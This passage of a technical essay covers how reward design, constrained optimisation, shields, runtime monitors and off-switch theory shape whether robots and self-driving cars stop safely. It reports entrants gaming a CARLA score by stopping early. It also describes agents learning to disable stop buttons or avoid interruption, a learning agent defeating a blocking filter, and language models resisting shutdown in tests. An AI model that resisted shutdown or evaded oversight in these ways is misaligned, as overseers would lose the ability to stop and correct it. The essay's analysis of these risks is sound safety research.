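The team therefore set their car's target speed to zero after 1.5 km when they entered the competition. On a set of validation routes, stopping early cut the share of the route completed from 69% to 11% but raised the driving score from 0.96 to 5.10. No good entry on the leaderboard had completed more than 18.1% of the routes, so the team concluded that all of these entries were stopping early, deliberately or not. Their own car would stop after 1.5 km even on an empty road, so its stops had nothing to do with safety.

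CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because entrants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the infraction factor is

*P* = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object and 0.40 for running a red light. If infractions occur at a steady rate and their coefficients would add up to *K* over the whole route, the score after a fraction *x* of the route is 100*x* / (1 + *Kx*). This always rises with *x*, so stopping early no longer improves the score, and a collision still doesn't end the run.

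Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, a normalised score that counts infractions per kilometre driven. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses it for long routes. The table applies all three formulas to a car that hits a pedestrian halfway along a 10 km route and commits only the infractions listed. The normalised column uses the heavier penalties that Zimmerlin and colleagues paired with their formula.

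| What the car does after the crash | Leaderboard 2.0 | Leaderboard 2.1 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 25 | 25 | 32 |
| Finishes the route | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Finishes, hitting one more pedestrian | 25 | 33 | 63 |
| Finishes, hitting two more pedestrians | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

Under all three formulas, finishing the route without another infraction scores at least twice as much as stopping. Under the 2.0 formula, hitting one more pedestrian cancels the gain from driving on. Under 2.1 it takes two, and under the normalised score a car that drives on and hits two more still scores well above one that stops. The 2.1 formula and the normalised score both removed the reward for stopping without cause, but they also reduced the penalty for further collisions once a car has had one. In the 2.1 formula, each additional pedestrian hit takes off fewer points than the last, and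 in the normalised score, every extra kilometre reduces the effect of earlier infractions.

The advantage of driving on shrinks towards the end of the route. Under the 2.1 formula, a car that hits the pedestrian after covering 90% of the route scores 45 if it stops and 50 if it finishes. If it runs one stop sign on the way to the finish, it scores 44.

Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short CARLA routes, also reports a success rate, the share of routes on which the car gets a perfect driving score. A collision makes the route a failure whatever the car does next, so the success rate gives no reward for driving on, but none for stopping either.

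### Behaviour after a simulated crash

Gerstenecker and colleagues observed that PlanT 2.0, a driving model trained to imitate a rule-based expert driver, drives on after crashes, which causes further impacts. They note that driving on can raise the model's CARLA score, whereas the simulator may end the route of a car that stays put because it counts the car as blocked.

The model learned from demonstrations, so the score can't have directly taught it to keep going after a crash. A more likely cause is that the expert rarely crashed, so the demonstrations contained few examples of what to do afterwards. The score matters later, when researchers use it to choose between models, because a version that stopped after every collision would probably rank lower.

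Zimmerlin and colleagues describe a similar case. Their model hit a vehicle while turning left across oncoming traffic, then returned to its lane and completed the route. They describe this as being able to "recover". In another of their examples, the model hit a vehicle and stopped, and a pedestrian then walked into it. They count this as a second collision, even though the car was stationary.

There seems to be little research on training cars to stop after a collision. None of the rewards and scores in this section credits a car for stopping after it hits someone. To teach cars to stop, researchers could start some training runs just after an impact, with a damaged car or a person close to the wheels. The simulation would also have to include how moving the car could injure that person further, because otherwise driving on would cause no harm in the simulation.

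Imitation learning could use demonstrations from an expert that stops after crashes. Some evidence suggests that small changes to an expert's behaviour carry over to the models trained on it. Zimmerlin and colleagues adjusted their expert to brake for pedestrians later and more sharply, once they were clearly in view. Models trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, even though the expert's own collision rate had not changed.

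A company could also leave the learned policy as it is and add a protective stop that triggers when the system detects a collision. The vehicle would then stop even if the policy would have driven on, though a collision the system missed would not trigger the stop.

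## Writing objectives that give stopping its due weight

Designers who use a fixed collision penalty have to guess its size, and most published guesses were far too low. Constrained optimisation lets them state how much harm they will accept, and the training process then finds the penalty.

### A limit on average harm

In constrained optimisation, the designer keeps two scores. One is the ordinary return *G*. The other is a cost, which here means a separate count of harm, such as one point for every step in contact with an obstacle. Training then looks for the policy that solves

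maximise E[*G*] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

where E[ ] is the average over runs and *d* is the budget for harm. Researchers call a task with this structure a constrained Markov decision process.

The usual way to solve it is to put a price on harm, called the Lagrange multiplier, *λ*. Training maximises E[*G*] − *λ* × (E[cost] − *d*), and after each round of runs it adjusts the price:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *η* × (average cost − *d*))

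Suppose the budget is 25, the step size *η* is 0.01 and *λ* starts at zero. If the policy's average cost is 75, *λ* rises to 0.5, so each point of cost now takes half a point off the return. If the average cost then drops to 45, *λ* rises to 0.7. It keeps rising until the average cost meets the budget, and falls if the cost drops below it.

This automates the advice from Knox and colleagues to start with a small penalty and raise it during training. The designer still has to choose *d*, which is as much a judgement about acceptable harm as choosing a penalty. A one-off cost for a crash doesn't affect whether the car stops afterwards, however high *λ* rises.

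### SafeVLA

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one with a Lagrange multiplier. Their simulated household robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both, in rooms with tight corners, fragile items and dangerous equipment. Each safety violation added one penalty point. The team set the limit at 20% of the points that the same kind of robot accumulated when trained for task success alone with FLaRe, an earlier method.

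| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, total cost fell by 84%. Subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed rate worked less well. On the hardest task, it left the cost at 18.2 and cut the success rate to 45%.

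The team also gave the robots instructions they had almost no chance of completing. The FLaRe robot kept colliding with things and had an average cost of 71.7. The SafeVLA robot's average cost was 2.2. It often explored for a while and then largely stopped moving, which is close to what a stop condition should achieve, although nobody had written one.

The method's weak point is its budget, which was set as a fraction of an unsafe robot's violations rather than at a level of harm that anyone had judged acceptable. On the hardest task, the trained robot still committed about eight violations per run. The result also depends on the robot meeting hazards in training. A robot trained in simple single rooms without the special hazards committed 5.0 violations per run when finding objects, instead of 1.9. The team also demonstrated the policy on a physical two-armed robot, but all the figures here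 come from simulation.

Later tests suggest that training for success alone leaves a lot of unsafe behaviour. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked existing robot models against rules such as not pressing on furniture with more than 200 newtons and not shifting a bystander object by more than 5 mm. Fifteen models succeeded at over 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet broke a rule in 18–28% of runs. The researchers then trained one model on 607 pairs of successful runs, each with a safe and an unsafe run from the same starting position. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

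### Rare disasters

A limit on average cost can permit a disaster if it is rare enough. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost four times that limit.

One alternative is to limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

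CVaR*ₐ* = average cost of the worst share *a* of runs

With *a* = 0.1, the policy in the example scores 100 and fails. Another option is to require P(cost > *ℓ*) ≤ *ε*, which limits how often the cost exceeds a level *ℓ* but not by how much. With *ℓ* = 25 and *ε* = 10%, the same policy would pass, and it would still pass if its ten bad runs cost 1,000 each.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst tenth of runs for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. In every combination of algorithm and task they reported, the cost of those runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. One algorithm kept its average cost within the budget, at 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139 and it made little progress on the tasks.

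They then tried four stricter kinds of constraint. One, based on an earlier method called Sauté RL, gives the policy its remaining budget as an input and replaces the task reward with a penalty once the budget is exceeded. If a single collision were enough to exceed the budget, this would work much like the flag that cancels progress rewards after a crash. None of the four brought the worst tenth within budget. As the constraints tightened, the robots lost nearly all their return and still had some runs with very high costs.

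On two tasks where the only thing counted against a simulated robot is running too fast, several methods met the tail limit and kept most of the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail limits work when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and productive. A running robot can do this by slowing down a little, but the navigating robots had hazards scattered around their goals.

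Even the worst tenth is too coarse a measure for serious crashes. If one run in 1,000 ends in a crash costing 100, the worst tenth averages only 1. A limit on the worst 0.1% would catch it, but then training sees one relevant run in every 1,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that tail estimates become unstable when the permitted probability is this small. Their method uses the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of all runs instead, through Cantelli's inequality:

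P(cost > *ℓ*) ≤ *σ*² / (*σ*² + (*ℓ* − *μ*)²), for *μ* < *ℓ*

It was the only method tested that reliably kept within the limit in all three environments. But it is cautious, because its bound can overstate the risk. For the policy with ten bad runs in 100, *μ* is 10 and *σ* is 30, so the bound on the chance of exceeding 25 is 80%, when the true figure is 10%. The method also can't account for a disaster that never happens in the training runs, because such a disaster doesn't raise *σ*.

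### Ranking safety above progress

A ranked objective removes the exchange rate between progress and harm. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sorts driving rules into priority classes and relaxes them in order of priority when the car can't satisfy them all. If *v*₁ measures how badly a plan breaks the most important rules, *v*₂ the next most important, and so on, the planner looks for the smallest value of

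(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, −progress)

and compares each entry only if all the earlier ones are tied. For the delivery vehicle at the flooded road, a top rule against entering standing water would rule out driving through, and the 25-minute detour would then beat waiting most of a day. A rule that the car must stay put after a collision would also settle the choice that a penalty can't, because the reward for the last 5 km would never enter the comparison.

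Ranking works less neatly when the rules concern risk. Nearly all movement carries some chance of a crash, so a planner that strictly minimised risk before considering progress would never leave the parking space. The designer has to set a tolerance *ε*:

choose the plan with the most progress among those with risk ≤ *ε*; if there are none, choose the plan with the lowest risk

The tolerance *ε* doesn't grow with the length of the wait, unlike the threshold *wT* / *C* for a car that loses points by waiting. But *ε* applies to each plan, and a car makes a new plan many times a second. If a car accepted an independent 0.1% risk of a crash 1,000 times, it would have a 63% chance of at least one crash. A sound tolerance therefore has to cover the whole trip or be far smaller.

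The right order of priority can also change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, groups rules into classes such as road users' safety, road compliance, progress and comfort. It lets an ambulance on duty put progress above road compliance so that it can drive against the traffic. This helps only if the vehicle recognises which situation it is in.

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, applied a kind of ranking to training. Their system estimates, for each situation, the best safety margin that the robot could still guarantee:

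*V* = max over policies of (min over future moments of the margin)

A positive *V* means that some way of continuing stays safe. In those situations, training optimizes only for the task, and elsewhere it optimizes only for getting back to safety. To test whether this separation mattered, a comparison version used the same estimate as a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. A small simulated wheeled robot reached its goal without any violation in 54% of runs with the separation, 33% with the penalty and 34% with SafeVLA's method. On the household task of fetching an object, the new method reached 49% and SafeVLA's 34%.

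These are clear improvements, but about half the runs still failed or broke a rule, and the method depends entirely on its estimate of *V*. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that learning *V* requires enough experience close to danger, which is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare. Despite the method's name, no shield runs on the robot after training.

### Shields and control barrier functions

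A shield checks each action just before the machine carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. *VLSA* (2025) argues for a shield on the grounds that training usually treats safety as a soft objective, so the robot's behaviour depends on what the model happens to output. A shield can work even if the policy learned from a bad reward.

Many shields use a control barrier function *h*, which is zero or positive in every state that counts as safe. The shield allows an action only if

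rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from danger, *h* may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If the policy proposes an action that breaks the inequality, the shield substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with maximum braking *b*. A natural choice for *h* is the distance that would be left over after full braking:

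*h* = distance − *v*² / (2*b*)

Its rate of change is −*v* − *va*/*b*, where *a* is the car's acceleration, so the inequality becomes

*a* ≤ *b* × (*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 20 metres per second with *b* = 5 m/s² and *α* = 0.5 per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop, and the shield sets these limits:

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
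| 80 m | 40 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

These limits don't include a reward for progress, so the policy can't trade them off against progress. But they are only as reliable as the model used to calculate them. On a wet road where the brakes manage 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop. At 60 metres it can no longer avoid the obstacle, but a shield that overestimates the braking still calculates 20 metres to spare and commands half braking. A shield also doesn't respond to a hazard that is missing from its model.

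The formula also assumes that standing still is safe, which is false on a railway crossing. After an impact, it can lead to the wrong action. If *h* measures the gap to a person and contact makes it negative, the inequality requires *h* to increase, so the shield may make the car move away from someone caught underneath it.

Shields can also stop a machine from doing its job. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot with no shield spilled the contents of a bag while lifting it. A shield that switched abruptly between the task policy and a safety policy prevented the spill but kept the robot from lifting the bag. In Tayal and Nambi's comparison, a barrier method called VisionCBF cut the average cost in household navigation from 13.2 to 1.2, slightly below that of their own method, but the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation fell from 45% to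 24%. With the wheeled robot, that share rose from 30% to 38%.

Some newer safety layers learn how to correct the policy. *VLA-Stem* (2026) leaves the robot model unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the path and timing of its movements. It completed 52.8% of simulated tasks without a collision, while the strongest safety method in the comparison completed 23.7%. A learned layer like this does not enforce an explicit inequality, so its protection depends on the situations covered in training.

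### Stopping to ask

A machine that can only carry on or give up has no good option when it is unsure. Designers can add an action in which it stops and asks a person, and give that action its own penalty.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out when asking pays for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task. They count costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one 11 including the work of undoing it, and a question 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

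acting: 11 − 10*p*

asking: 6 − 1.5*p*

so asking is cheaper whenever *p* is below 0.59. If a question costs only 1, the threshold rises to 0.82. At 6 it falls to 0.24, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna then told six open vision-language models these penalties and let them choose. None adjusted its behaviour properly. Three asked every time, even when the penalty for a question was 10, and another asked in at most 29% of cases, even when the penalty was 1. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. They conclude that designers should base the decision on measured accuracy and stated penalties, which seems right given how badly the models made the decision themselves.

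*CATWAY* (2026) adds the option of refusing. Its costs include 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 1 for a needless question, 2 for asking about an instruction that turns out to be unsafe and 4 for a needless refusal. If *p* is now the probability that an instruction is unsafe, and the instruction is otherwise clear and safe, then executing it costs 20*p* on average, asking costs 1 + *p* and refusing costs 4(1 − *p*). The robot should go ahead when *p* is below about 5%, ask between 5% and 60%, and refuse above 60%. If unsafe execution cost 100 instead, the robot should start asking at about 1%.

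To prevent constant interruptions, *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) penalizes a question heavily if it comes just after the previous one, and less as time passes. This suits questions about what someone would like to eat. For hazards, the same penalty would discourage a robot from asking about a second danger soon after the first, so safety questions probably need a separate penalty.

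The penalty for asking a question should also stay fixed while the car waits for an answer. If it grew, a slow reply would favour driving on. The car needs somewhere safe to wait as well.

Other designs use an error rate instead of penalties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes KnowNo, in which a robot scores its possible actions and discards those below a threshold set from past examples. If one action remains, the robot proceeds, and if several remain, it asks for help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses the same technique and lets the user choose an error budget *ε*, so that the remaining actions include the correct one with probability at least 1 − *ε*. This guarantee holds on average over situations like the past examples, so it offers little assurance in a flood if none of those examples included one. It also counts all errors equally, whether the robot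 spills a drink or injures a person.

### Warnings that come too late

Most of these methods need a sign of danger before the harm occurs, but in many driving simulators the cost signal stays at zero until a collision. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained cars with a Lagrange multiplier in MetaDrive's densest traffic, and 31.6% of runs ended with more than four times the permitted cost. They then added scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a description, such as one of a car about to hit a barrier. The share of such runs fell to 19.4% in dense traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in light traffic.

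The improvement doesn't seem to come from advance warning, since none of the CLIP scores rose before a collision in a separate racing task. Some of the improvement in dense traffic may come from cars driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of runs had no cost and hardly any reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

A late signal can also make a robot too cautious. When Tayal and Nambi replaced their graded safety margin with one that changed only on collision, the wheeled robot's cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but it reached its goal safely in 31% of runs instead of 54%. They attribute this to the new margin not showing how close each situation was to danger. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to warn robots earlier by training them on the near-future costs that a video model predicts.

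Some harms can barely be detected in advance by measuring the quantity that defines them. Fan and colleagues found that when a robot arm pressed too hard in a tabletop task, the excess force typically lasted a single control step. A robot that waits for the force reading to climb will react too late, so it has to slow down before contact, based on distance and speed.

Some tasks may be impossible to do safely. In one of the simulated kitchen tasks, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a safety rule. Either the rule is too strict for that task or the robot should decline the task, and someone has to decide which before any of these methods can give the right answer.

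## Objectives and the command to shut down

People press a stop button when they see something going wrong that the machine hasn't responded to. If the machine learns from rewards, stopping it usually lowers its total reward, because it receives none while stopped. Behaviour that makes a button press less likely can therefore earn more reward.

Designers often intend a robot to get more reward when no one stops it. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a real car to follow a lane, with a reward equal to the distance it drove before the safety driver took control. The car could get more reward by driving well enough that the driver didn't intervene. But if it had also been able to lock the driver out, the same reward would have favoured that too.

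Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small simulated warehouse to test for this. A robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route leads through a corridor where robots often have to be off so that they don't hit workers. Half the time, the off switch freezes the robot there for the rest of the run. On a longer route, the robot can step on a button that disables the switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, gives the routes as 8 and 12 steps. The expected returns are therefore

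direct route: 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29

disabling the switch: 50 − 12 = 38

The robot scores higher on average by disabling the switch whenever the chance of being frozen is above about 3%. The 50 points for reaching the goal are enough to make this true, even though the robot gets no reward for staying switched on.

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated robot learns by trial and error that it gets more reward if it makes a detour to disable its stop button and then returns to its task. The paper proposes feeding the robot simulated observations after someone presses the button, so that it registers itself as still working and loses no reward.

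These are toy simulations, and there seems to be no published case of a commercial robot or vehicle learning to disable its stop button. Most of these machines probably have no action that would disable it. But a robot can also learn to avoid the places where people tend to press the button, which requires no special action.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners still consider carrying boxes more important.

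Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's policy with another, such as stopping all movement. They call a learning policy safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to choose the actions that would be best without further interruptions. If it were safely interruptible, the warehouse robot would keep going outside, and people would keep carrying it in when it rained.

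Whether a learning algorithm has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the future reward from each action. They update their estimates towards different targets:

Q-learning: reward + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose driving on from a spot is worth 40 points, stopping there is worth nothing, and people stop the robot there half the time. Without discounting, Q-learning values the spot at 40, because driving on is still the best action even when a person prevents it. Sarsa averages in the forced stops and values the spot at 20, so the robot may learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead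 of the one the person imposed.

They left open whether other methods could be fixed as easily, particularly those that search directly for a good policy. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that methods that keep whichever policy gets the most reward, such as evolution strategies, favour avoiding interruptions. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a learning agent found inputs that defeated a filter meant to block its actions. However, an algorithm that ignores interruptions also won't learn to avoid damage that changes how the robot's motors respond.

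The guarantee for Q-learning applies only in the long run, and it requires the button to fail sometimes. If people always stopped the robot at the same spot, it would never learn what lay beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let it ignore some presses, with a probability that falls towards zero. Under one of their schedules, with its constant set to 1, the robot still has a 7% chance of ignoring a press at a given step after a million steps, which makes this method unsuitable for an emergency stop. A company can avoid the problem by finishing the training before anyone needs the button, since presses can't distort a policy that is no longer being trained.

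The problem could return if the company later trains on recordings of those stops. Q-learning is unaffected by a stop only if the training treats the stop as an override of the robot's action. In the simulated warehouse, the freeze is part of the environment, so disabling the switch scores best under Q-learning too.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a reason for a robot to avoid its off switch, while *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for an objective that gives the robot a reason to keep the switch working. The robot in the paper tries to maximise the value of its actions to a person, but is unsure of that value. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

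Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1, and the person knows which. The expected payoffs are

acting: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

switching off: 0

deferring: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is worth 4 points more than acting because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the other two choices, and better if the robot believes the action could be good or bad.

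People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, then

deferring: 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 40 × *e* = 9 − 13*e*

This beats acting as long as *e* is below 4/13, or about 0.31. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes to make acting the better choice:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which acting scores higher |
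|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and 10 × (1 − *e*) by deferring to a person who errs with probability *e*. Deferring can't benefit the robot, even if the person never errs, because no answer would change its estimate. If it were certain the action was worth −40, its best choice would be to switch itself off without asking. A robot that treats a fixed reward function as definitive also has no incentive to defer, even if the function is wrong.

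Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. They note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Such a person might wrongly block the +10 action 27% of the time but allow the −40 action only 2% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 6.5, still more than acting.

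### Objections and replies

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to make a robot stop deferring to a person. In one example, a robot believes that booking a hotel for someone is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a person who never errs is worth 40.5. If the person errs more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is the better choice. If the robot could hear the answer and then decide for itself, asking would do no harm, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever the person said.

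One reply is that a robot should override a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and this reply requires them to specify the robot's beliefs about those preferences correctly instead. This seems a strong objection to any claim that uncertainty guarantees obedience, though uncertainty may still make obedience more common.

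Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot has to learn what a person values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has corrupted the robot's reward, so that an outcome worth −50 can look like +54. The faulty robot ignores an instruction to shut down because the instruction can't correct the error. Hard-coding the robot to obey restores a positive expected payoff, unless the robot can take a route that avoids the button.

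Carey also tried giving the robot a bonus for shutting down. A large bonus makes it shut down even when its reward function is correct. A bonus equal to what it would have earned by continuing is very fragile. The robot accepts the shutdown if avoiding the button would lose it 0.01 points, but avoids the button if doing so would gain it 0.01 points.

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that deletes files using code written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the person knows which system is running, and only the assistant knows which code it has. The assistant does best by running the old code without asking, because a mismatch does little damage, and asking before it runs the new code, which could crash the computer. This policy scores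 1.75 on average, compared with 1 for always asking. The same could apply to a car whose sensors detect more of the road than its remote operator can see.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) answers this by ranking deference and access to the switch above the task reward, much as a ranked driving objective puts safety above progress. The paper proves that an agent with this ranking obeys in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. The file-deleting assistant would presumably have to give up the extra 0.75 points.

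Further problems arise when the game has many rounds. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a robot with 100 rounds to play, one action worth −1 and another worth +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut down, it scores higher by staying on and proposing the good one. Letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. Questions also take people's time, so the robot's best policy is sometimes to act without asking, as with the robot arm that can ask for help. In the game's favour, the post adds that robots which fail to obey in these examples typically pause or act cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person rejected.

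Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request to stop is evidence that continuing could end badly, and that an agent that cares about human preferences has a further reason to comply. Thorstad is questioning arguments about existential catastrophe, and the reply is less reassuring about a robot trained to earn points for distance or deliveries, because its reward may give no weight to a request. Language models now control some robots, and Thorstad reports that some models resisted shutdown in tests but that clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated the resistance.

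### A stop that bypasses the policy

Engineers can stop physical machines more directly, with a stop circuit that doesn't pass through the policy. When someone presses the button, the circuit cuts power to the motors or applies the brakes, whatever the policy commands. Stopping therefore doesn't depend on how the robot learned or whether it is uncertain about its objective. Thornley similarly argues that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, can't prevent people from shutting it down, so its goals don't affect whether it stops.

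The whole path from the button to the motors has to be independent of the computer that runs the policy. If the press arrives as a message to that computer, a software fault there could block it. A passenger's request to stop a robotaxi lacks this independence if the car relies on its driving software to carry it out. The robot must also be unable to avoid the button, as Carey's example shows. For instance, a wireless stop fails if the robot drives out of range, unless losing the signal also stops the robot.

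An independent circuit guarantees that pressing the stop button works, but training can still influence how often a stop is triggered. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022) describes a driving policy that is penalised whenever it triggers a separate emergency braking system, and so learns not to trigger it. This encourages safer driving if the system brakes in every dangerous situation, but the policy isn't penalised for entering situations the system misses. Penalising dangerous driving, such as getting too close to the car ahead, is probably safer than penalising the stop.

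A circuit that stops a machine's motion protects people only if the machine is safe once it stops. For a drone in flight or a car in the fast lane, the stop command has to start a controlled landing or a drive to the roadside. Industrial standards make a related distinction between cutting power at once and braking under power before cutting it. Designers can give this maneuver to a separate, simpler controller, which keeps the stop command independent of the learned policy. But the stop then depends on that controller working and having accurate enough information about the machine's surroundings.

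## Monitoring for hazardous conditions during operation

A stop circuit or backup controller does nothing until something triggers it. If no person is watching, that has to be a runtime monitor, a component that checks the machine while it operates and starts a fallback when a measurement crosses a limit.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe a simple monitor for a rover that drives itself along laboratory corridors. A lidar scans the surroundings ten times a second. The software discards every point higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. It compares these with thresholds that define three zones. The rover may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and up to 1 metre per second in the middle zone. An obstacle in the inner zone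 triggers a stop, and a person has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command followed within 100 milliseconds, but the rover still had to brake on a slippery floor. To check that the thresholds left enough room, the team drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second.

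This monitor measures only distance, so it probably wouldn't stop the rover at a puddle or at the top of a staircase.

### The Simplex arrangement

The rover's software follows the Simplex architecture, which engineers first developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A complex controller, which does the job well but isn't guaranteed to be safe, runs the machine until it gets close to danger. A monitor then switches to a simple controller that does less but that engineers can trust.

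The rover's complex controller is a neural network, and its training reward had the same flaw as the 2019 roundabout reward. If discounting is ignored, the rover lost 1,000 points for standing still for a full run but only about 100 for crashing immediately. Nesti and colleagues say they didn't optimise the reward because their subject was the architecture. The monitor applies the same limits whatever the network has learned.

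The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. The team also balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, and estimated the range of angles and speeds from which the simple controller could bring the pendulum back. The monitor switched to the simple controller when a push took the pendulum too far from upright, and returned control to the network only once the pendulum was well inside the range. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) points out that the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe this range. If they overestimate it, the monitor switches too late, and if they underestimate it, the monitor switches when it doesn't need to.

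Running two copies of the same neural network would add little protection, because both would tend to make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The rover's simple controller uses neither a neural network nor the camera. But both controllers get their distances from the same lidar and run on the same circuit board, so a single fault could disable both. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) says a safety case has to examine shared parts, including sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory.

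### How early a warning must come

A car travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a braking rate *b*, needs this distance to stop:

distance = *vt* + *v*² / (2*b*)

At 29 metres per second (65 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the car covers 14.5 metres before it starts to brake and 105 metres while braking, or about 120 metres in all. If the warning came 80 metres before the hazard, the car would still be travelling at about 18 metres per second when it reached it. The table shows how much one more second of delay adds.

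| Speed | Distance needed with 0.5 s delay | Distance needed with 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 18 m | 28 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 60 m | 80 m |
| 29 m/s (65 mph) | 120 m | 149 m |

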